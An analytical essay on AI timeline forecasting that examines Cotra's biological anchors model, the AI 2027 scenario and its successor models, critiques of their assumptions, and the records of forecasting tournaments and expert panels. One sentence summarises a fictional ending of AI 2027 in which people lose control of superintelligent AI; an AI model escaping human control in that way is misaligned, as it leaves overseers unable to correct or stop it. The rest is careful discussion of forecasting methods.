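Human-level AI has no history to extrapolate, so some forecasters extrapolate quantities that have one, such as the price of computing, and estimate what values human-level AI would require. These models give a probability for each year, and because their inputs are public, anyone can change one and see how far the date moves. The best-known examples are the "biological anchors" model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 and the models behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025.

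### Biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model needs four estimates:

1. How many calculations would it take to train such a system with the methods of 2020?
2. How fast will better algorithms reduce that number? Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
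3. How many calculations will a dollar buy? Cotra assumed a doubling every 2.5 years.
4. How much will the biggest spender pay for one training run? Cotra assumed a billion dollars in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached about 1% of the American economy.

Let R be the first number, a(t) the saving from better algorithms by year t, h(t) the calculations per dollar and S(t) the spending. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by year t is then

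$$P(t) = \Pr\left[\,R \le S(t)\,h(t)\,a(t)\,\right]$$

The right-hand side of the inequality is often called effective compute. It grows fairly smoothly, so most of the spread in the dates comes from uncertainty about R.

Cotra estimated R using six comparisons with biology, called anchors. The lowest, about 10²⁴ calculations, is the number a human brain performs by age 32 if it performs about 10¹⁵ a second. Perhaps a machine could learn as much with the same number. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is a guess at all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Three others assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and differ in how long the network must act before its performance can be judged. If that period is a thousand seconds instead of one, training takes a thousand times as much computation. The sixth anchor uses the size of the human genome.

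The three neural-network anchors got 65% of the weight, evolution and the genome got 10% each, and a human lifetime got 5%. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of them would be enough. This gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, or 2052 in Cotra's best-guess settings. More aggressive settings gave a median near 2040, and more conservative ones gave 2090.

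### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's guess of a billion-dollar training run was good, since the largest runs of 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, "What Happened With Bio Anchors?", finds that most of the model's premises held up and attributes its late date mainly to the rate of algorithmic progress it assumed.

The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumes that algorithms contribute 0.4 doublings a year, hardware another 0.4 and spending 0.5, so effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. That equals 1.5 doublings a year from algorithms alone and raises the total to 2.4. Suppose that transformative AI needs ten million times the effective compute of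 the largest training run in 2025, or about 23 doublings. Reaching that level would take about 18 years at Cotra's rates, but less than ten using Epoch's estimate for algorithms.

In 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the other half of the model, arguing that the brain's use of computation does not show how much an artificial method will need, just as nobody could have used a bird's energy use to predict when the aeroplane would be invented. This seems right about the anchors, which span seventeen powers of ten and so rule out very little. But the model's known errors are in its rates, which have nothing to do with biology, and the anchors remain almost untested. Allowing for better algorithms, the largest training runs of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ calculations in 2020 terms, far above the human-lifetime anchor and about a trillionth of the evolution anchor.

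In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and she was using a somewhat lower bar, AI that could automate research. In a discussion in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Her median moved partly because the event she was forecasting changed. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives.

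She has since made forecasts that can be checked much sooner. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, up from five, according to METR, which measures these horizons and now employs Cotra. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median, though METR's range for the new model ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast already felt much too conservative.

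### A story and a probability distribution

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming, then its research, and are superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending the company races on and people lose control, and in the other it slows down in time. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario became one of the most widely read documents about AI's future.

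Many readers took the title "AI 2027" for the authors' best estimate of the date. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The medians are later because such distributions are lopsided. AI can't arrive much earlier than next year, but it could arrive decades later, and those late possibilities push the median later even though no single late year is likely.

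Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author, said on the interview podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder", an early milestone that the story places in 2027, was 2030. In an online comment about METR's early results, Lifland put the chance of human-level AI by 2027 at 20 to 25%, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a January 2026 post in which the team corrected press reports and said they had never been confident about 2027.

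The team can fairly say this, but they chose the title. They also call the scenario their "best guess", and a single story can't show a probability distribution.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next. One of them wrote in an online discussion that the result was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. A reader answered that picking the most likely next step each time produces a story faster than the most likely one. Suppose a story has three stages, each with a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 24. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome gets a total of 18 months. But that total has only a 22% chance, while the most likely total, 36 months, has a 43% chance.

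Every event added to the AI 2027 story makes the whole less likely, so it has almost no chance of coming true in full. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks a specific story is still worth having, even if it is unlikely, because people can examine it and argue with it. The team gives its probabilities in the supplements.

### How shrinking doublings fix a date

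One of those supplements forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive by extrapolating time horizons. In METR's data, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. The model gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would be quicker than the last.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, n doublings take

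$$T\left(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}\right) = T\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

months. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks to nothing, and the total approaches T/(1 − r). With a first doubling of 4 months and each later one 10% shorter, r is 0.9 and the total is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. An unlimited number of doublings fits into those 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. If each doubling is only 5% shorter, the date is 80 months away. If the doublings don't get shorter, it never comes.

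Written as a formula for the horizon H at month t, the 10% case is

$$H(t) = \frac{H_0}{(1 - t/40)^{6.58}}$$

where H₀ is today's horizon. This is hyperbolic growth, with von Foerster's equation turned to a new subject.

A superhuman coder doesn't need an infinite horizon, so the table also shows how long finite targets take.

| Doublings | Increase in horizon | Constant 4 months | 5% shorter each time | 10% shorter each time |
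|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 20 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 40 months | 32 months | 26 months |
| 15 | about 33,000 times | 60 months | 43 months | 32 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 80 months | 51 months | 35 months |
| Unlimited | infinite | never | 80 months | 40 months |

After five doublings, the three curves are only four months apart, a gap that is hard to detect with measurements as noisy as METR's. By the fifteenth doubling, the gap is more than two years. The early data therefore can't be used to test the assumption that most affects the date.

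The 10% curve is also odd because its date barely depends on how good AI is today, which means the model uses little of the evidence about AI. Only about three months pass between the fifteenth and the twentieth doubling. If the target seems to be 15 doublings away but today's horizon has been overestimated by a factor of 32, or five doublings, correcting the error delays the model's date by only those three months. The delay would be twenty months if every doubling took the same time.

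### The critique and the reply

The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this insensitivity one of the main objections in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The blogger also argued that neither the data nor the stated reasons justified the shrinking curve, and that the write-up described calculations the simulation didn't use. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, agreed with parts of it and promised several changes.

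Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, but they didn't accept the critique's main conclusion. They thought the critique wasn't strong enough to overturn the claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

Their best argument for the curve is that an AI able to do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so for AI to get there, the doublings must speed up at some point. This is also plausible in practice, because someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one. But the argument shows only that r must eventually fall below 1. It doesn't establish whether r is 0.9 or 0.95, or whether the speeding-up has begun.

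titotal's criticism was therefore mostly right about the model, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's claim survives it, because "a serious possibility" never needed a model this precise. The blogger nostalgebraist drew the natural conclusion, which is that readers who doubted a near-term intelligence explosion before seeing the model had no reason to change their minds afterwards. The model organised its builders' beliefs. It added little evidence for them.

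By August 2026 the team had largely conceded the point about time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists as "huge weaknesses" that nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to full automation of coding, and that people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up.

### Was the scenario on schedule?

*AI 2027* contains many figures that anyone can compare with events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions by measuring how fast each quantity was moving as a fraction of the predicted pace. In February they put overall progress at about 65% of that pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on time. At that rate, the events predicted between the story's publication and the end of 2027 would take 51 months instead of 33, lasting until mid-2029. More data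 raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August the team gave a range of 70 to 90%.

The result depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined them by category, which gave between 58 and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide and led with the lower result. That choice counts in their favour, given that Kurzweil, grading his own predictions, reported twice the accuracy that outside volunteers found.

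The speed-up of AI research by AI matters more than the other categories because it drives the intelligence explosion in AI 2027. In February, the forecasters estimated that this speed-up had reached only 17% of its predicted level. Part of the gap arose because they now thought AI had been helping less at the start of the story than they had assumed in 2025. Data centres and benchmark scores did much to raise the average across categories. Company revenue was at 80% of the prediction in February and later exceeded it.

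AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2026 have a mixed record. Lifland and his co-authors judged the early-2026 section, titled "Coding Automation", to be very close to what happened. The mid-2026 section was less accurate, because China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort and the leading American companies weren't as secure as they were in the story. The predicted Chinese lag of about six months was roughly right.

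### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team, now working as the AI Futures Project, replaced the first model with the AI Futures Model. The new model still estimates when AI will automate coding, but it then simulates how automated programmers speed up research, how research raises effective compute, and how higher effective compute automates more of the research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

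The new model put full coding automation about three years later than the old one, mostly because its estimate of the speed-up from AI before that point was smaller. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The team attributed the change to evidence from the first months of 2026, when Cotra also found her January forecast too cautious.

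In August they added two ways of dating the Automated Coder, one from the revenue of AI companies and one from "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers at these companies work with AI than without it. They preferred uplift. If u is today's uplift, u* the level at which AI no longer needs the programmers, and d the time in which u − 1 doubles, the wait is

$$d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^{*}-1}{u-1}\right)$$

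Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 4.2 doublings over 21 months, ending in May 2028. The choice of threshold has little effect on the date, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. This is an improvement on time horizons, for which nobody could name a threshold.

Today's uplift in programmers' productivity matters more. METR had measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it suspected was biased downward, while the geometric mean in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4. With everything else unchanged, the model gives September 2027 for an uplift of 4 and May 2029 for 1.2. Unlike the shape of the curve that the old model depended on, uplift can be measured, but so far people mostly estimate it by asking programmers how productive they feel.

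The full forecasts in August, after each person had adjusted the model's output by judgement, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who built the same model disagree about the median by more than two years and about the upper end by forty years. Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that their three methods gave similar dates. But they admitted in a footnote that they might have been subconsciously choosing parameters to confirm their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting his own parameters. Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence if the same person picks the inputs for all of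 them.

### The update of November 2026

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

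By METR's figures, progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make it about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, explains that the team's reconstruction of *AI 2027* reaches 1.7 around April 2027, so reality would be about five months ahead of the story. In August the same team had said that reality was running behind the story, but that comparison covered many quantities. The November one covers only the speed-up from AI, which had been the scenario's worst category in February.

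The team then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Median February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on software research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
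| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These are less independent than they look in a table, because nearly all of them use evidence about one company from the same few months.

The update reports that, in August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The forecasters looked for the cause of this embarrassing result but reached no strong conclusion. They had lengthened their timelines in December 2025 because they expected less of this early speed-up, a change in the wrong direction if METR is right.

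A 4% chance means odds of 24 to 1 against. To make those odds even, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it weren't. 凤凰网 notes that a public curve supports the 1.9, but that much less public evidence supports the 80% share, which METR itself called a guess. Anyone who believed the August model should therefore have doubted the 1.7. Lifland and colleagues trusted METR and doubted their model, which may well have been the right choice. But this means that the model's confident prediction against the speed-up in August had little influence on what they believed in November.

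To get February 2027, the team kept only the rare simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up. This filtering is correct if the model's structure is sound and only its parameters were off, but if the structure is wrong, it just selects the most unusual outputs of a bad model. Adding a second condition, that the speed-up in May was 1.2-fold, made the predictions slower, so the result depends a good deal on how much of the recent past the model has to match.

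### Is 1.7 the right input?

Economists' standard assumptions connect the 1.7 to the productivity gain researchers would notice in their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling of the pace of overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on two inputs, researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises the required gain to around 10 times today. Anthropic's staff report about 12 times in informal polls. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence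 within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had made a similar calculation and then lost confidence in it. If AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest models instead of an older one. From those answers, Tadepalli estimates that the newest models make labour only about 1.3 times as productive and overall progress 10 to 12% faster.

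Something else would then have to explain most of Anthropic's acceleration, and Tadepalli suggests faster growth in computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing for training but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing to experiment with. If computing for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

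The OpenAI answers are better evidence than the Slack polls, because it is easier to imagine giving up colleagues than to estimate a multiplier for one's own productivity. However, they come from a different company and compare new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. The true uplift is probably between 1.1 and 1.7, and under the uplift formula even that small a difference could move the date by years. Tadepalli's other objection, that going from AI research to mastery of every profession requires slow, real-world data, doesn't depend on the uplift number, because METR studied only AI's effect on AI research.

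Others changed their forecasts less than the AI Futures Project did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in late November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

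### Responsive or unconstrained?

Kokotajlo's dates have moved four times in twenty months, later once and then earlier three times. A critic could argue that a model that produces a new date every quarter doesn't constrain what anyone predicts, and his team could reply that new evidence arrived every quarter. Both explanations are consistent with the dates having changed, so readers have to look at the pattern of the revisions to judge between them.

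A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next quarter should raise it now, so the direction of honest revisions shouldn't be predictable. The AI Futures Project passes a weak version of this test because it has moved its forecasts in both directions, whereas Kurzweil has only pushed back his date for defeating ageing. The project's last three revisions all went the same way, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so it proves little. Mowshowitz still suspects that forecasters update late. He writes that many people's November updates repaired "their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their pace for months.

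The size of the revisions can be tested too. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that if someone updates correctly from a first probability p₀ until the question is settled, the squared changes should on average add up to

$$E\left[\sum_i (p_{i+1}-p_i)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates rationally, the squared changes in their forecast should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. Three swings between 30% and 60% add up to 0.27 before then, which suggests the forecaster is reacting to noise. Bad luck can push the total above the expected amount on one question, but a forecaster who exceeds it on average across many questions is moving too much.

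The AI Futures Project publishes full distributions, so outsiders can almost run this test on it, but the question keeps changing. In 2025 the headline milestone was a superhuman coder, for most of 2026 it was an Automated Coder, and in November it became a Superhuman AI Researcher. In August the team also made explicit that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which some members had been assuming all along and others hadn't. Each change has a sensible reason, but forecasts made before and after it can't be compared directly. The team could fix this with little effort by continuing to report one old question, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, beside every new one, and by keeping each retired model running unchanged so that people can see whether its replacement does better.

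Forecasts of intermediate quantities are the quickest way to check a model. The 4% forecast showed within three months that something in the model was wrong. A similar forecast now, of the speed-up in mid-2027, would constrain the team more than another median date.

The final event is hard to settle because it depends on whether a company "would rather" keep its AI researchers than its human ones. No company will face that choice, so a referee would need inside access or surveys like OpenAI's. The condition that there be no substantial deliberate slowdown also needs a referee. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and some company has postponed a model by a few months for safety, someone will have to decide whether that delay counts. The rule for deciding this should be set in advance.

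## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI

Someone still has to judge whether the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts come true. Organisers of forecasting tournaments write the rules for settling each question before anyone answers it. They also put the same questions to many people, so readers can compare groups, such as AI experts and people with good forecasting records.

### The tournament of 2022

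In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and answered shorter-term questions on the same subjects. Eighty-nine of them were superforecasters, people selected because they were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. The questions in those tournaments were mostly political or economic and looked ahead two years at most. The other 80 participants were experts, including 32 on AI.

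Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later moved to mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so it gave prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, as Rose Hadshar describes in a write-up of the AI results. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. This gives people a reason to think hard about questions that may not resolve in their lifetimes. But it rewards knowing what others believe, so it can't expose a mistake that everyone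 shares. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that this may simply reflect a small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI, with a median chance of AI-caused extinction of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

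Months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants also said that they were tired from months of forecasting by the time the experts and superforecasters met, and that they had to argue in written comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

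Estimates this small also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought the experts and superforecasters were less affected by the wording, which is plausible, but nobody had tested them.

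One question in the tournament covered a measurable version of a singularity, in which world output grows by more than 15% (about five times the recent rate) in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave such growth a 2.75% chance, and the median expert gave it 19%.

In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked about this event twice. AI experts gave a 5% chance of such growth by 2100, but a 15% chance by 2070 of "transformative AI", which the survey defined as the same growth. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2070 can't be higher than the one for 2100. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3% by 2100 and 3.8% by 2070. Like the AI researchers in Grace's surveys, both groups seem to have reacted to the label as well as the event.

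### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition problems for school pupils, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

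| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. On that question, the Brier scores of the two group forecasts were

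$$(1-0.023)^2 \approx 0.95 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-0.086)^2 \approx 0.84$$

for the superforecasters and the experts respectively. Both are terrible, since anyone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25.

The Brier score makes the two groups look more alike than they were, because it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. The experts thought gold at the olympiad almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should therefore have favoured the experts by almost 4 to 1 after the result, at least on questions of this kind. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that because the outcomes were not independent. The rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of them.

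The tournament's participants also had a warning from an earlier forecast. *Language models surprised us*, a history written in 2023, describes forecasting competitions on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks that began in 2021. Forecasters in the first competition expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. That result came out as the tournament was starting, and its participants still underestimated progress.

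People who forecast AI don't always err in this direction. Epoch AI analysed 421 volunteers' forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on a test of software repairs (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too low on one of cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual). But they were forecasting only one year ahead instead of three. Even so, they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion.

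### Too much hydrogen, too little AI

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

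On all of these questions, the experts expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. They may have expected more because people enter fields they are optimistic about, a selection effect that AI Impacts described among AI researchers. If so, the experts' better results on AI are partly due to a general optimism that happened to suit AI, and are weaker evidence of insight into AI than the table suggests.

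The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average would have ranked at about the third percentile among the participants.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This fits the record of technology forecasts since the 1960s, in which trend extrapolation usually did better than expert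 opinion.

### Does a good record carry over to the long run?

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter didn't hold systematically different views from the least accurate quarter, and the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero.

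This matters for singularity claims because nobody can score a prediction for 2045 today, so people judge it by what its author got right before. Kurzweil's admirers cite his 86%, and sceptics point to superforecasters, who have good records and mostly don't expect a singularity. The tournament's data support neither argument. A superforecaster's success with elections and oil prices doesn't show that extinction by AI is improbable, and foreseeing the olympiad gold doesn't show that machines will take over.

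The result is weaker than it sounds, though, since a real link could easily have stayed hidden. If accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, the correlation that the institute observes will be smaller than the true one:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from skill rather than luck. If reliability is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.25 shows up as about 0.13. Among 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute couldn't have detected a correlation that small. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI.

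Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years. The most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so outcomes in 2024 may not show which group is right about 2100.

Forecasters who disagree about the long-term risk from AI therefore need a question about the near future on which they also disagree. In a Forecasting Research Institute follow-up project, 22 people worked together to find such questions, looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. The worried participants, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. A person who announces a singularity can do the same by naming something unusual that should happen within two or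 three years if the claim is true. Vinge's signs were an attempt at this, but most were too vague.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Hadshar reports median forecasts of 1% among superforecasters and 9% among AI experts, though only five AI experts answered. Relying on Bostrom's judgment avoids a long dispute over how to define AGI, but forecasters then have to predict his opinion as well as progress in AI.

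### A panel that answers every month

A tournament records what people thought at one moment. Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to the same people about once a month and is due to continue until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. They also explain their reasons in writing, and these explanations totaled 1.7 million words in the first three surveys.

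The panel's forecasts show little sign that economists are more skeptical of AI than employees of AI companies, despite the two groups' reputations. The institute compared the types of expert on many questions, and 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The large disagreements are between individuals within each profession.

In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems, was proved in November 2026, so a 60% forecast gets a seemingly respectable Brier score of 0.16.

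A forecast with a distant deadline can score well even if its author was badly wrong about the pace, because the score does not reflect how early the event came. If the probability had been the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would have meant only about an 8% chance by November 2026. Most panellists presumably expected AI to be better at mathematics in the 2030s than in 2026, which makes the figure lower still.

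### Forecasts of AI-driven research

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey of the panel about the mechanism behind the intelligence explosion. As an indicator, the institute asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

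A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The difference between the 14% forecast and the 33% result is therefore about three problems, which a slightly easier set could produce. The forecast was clearly too low, but this one result is not enough to tell how far the panel misjudged progress in programming.

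The panel also forecast how AI might affect companies. It estimated when three firms with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion, which would probably require AI to do most of the work. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by the end of 2033. All groups gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such events are well defined, but they differ from an intelligence explosion. A firm might reach that value with five employees because of one popular product, and AI could double the speed of research inside a laboratory that still employs thousands.

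### The date of 2050, and its condition

The panel's best-known date comes from its survey of April and May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025.
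- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panellists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and the year 2047.

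The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century, so it isn't the year by which the median expert thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

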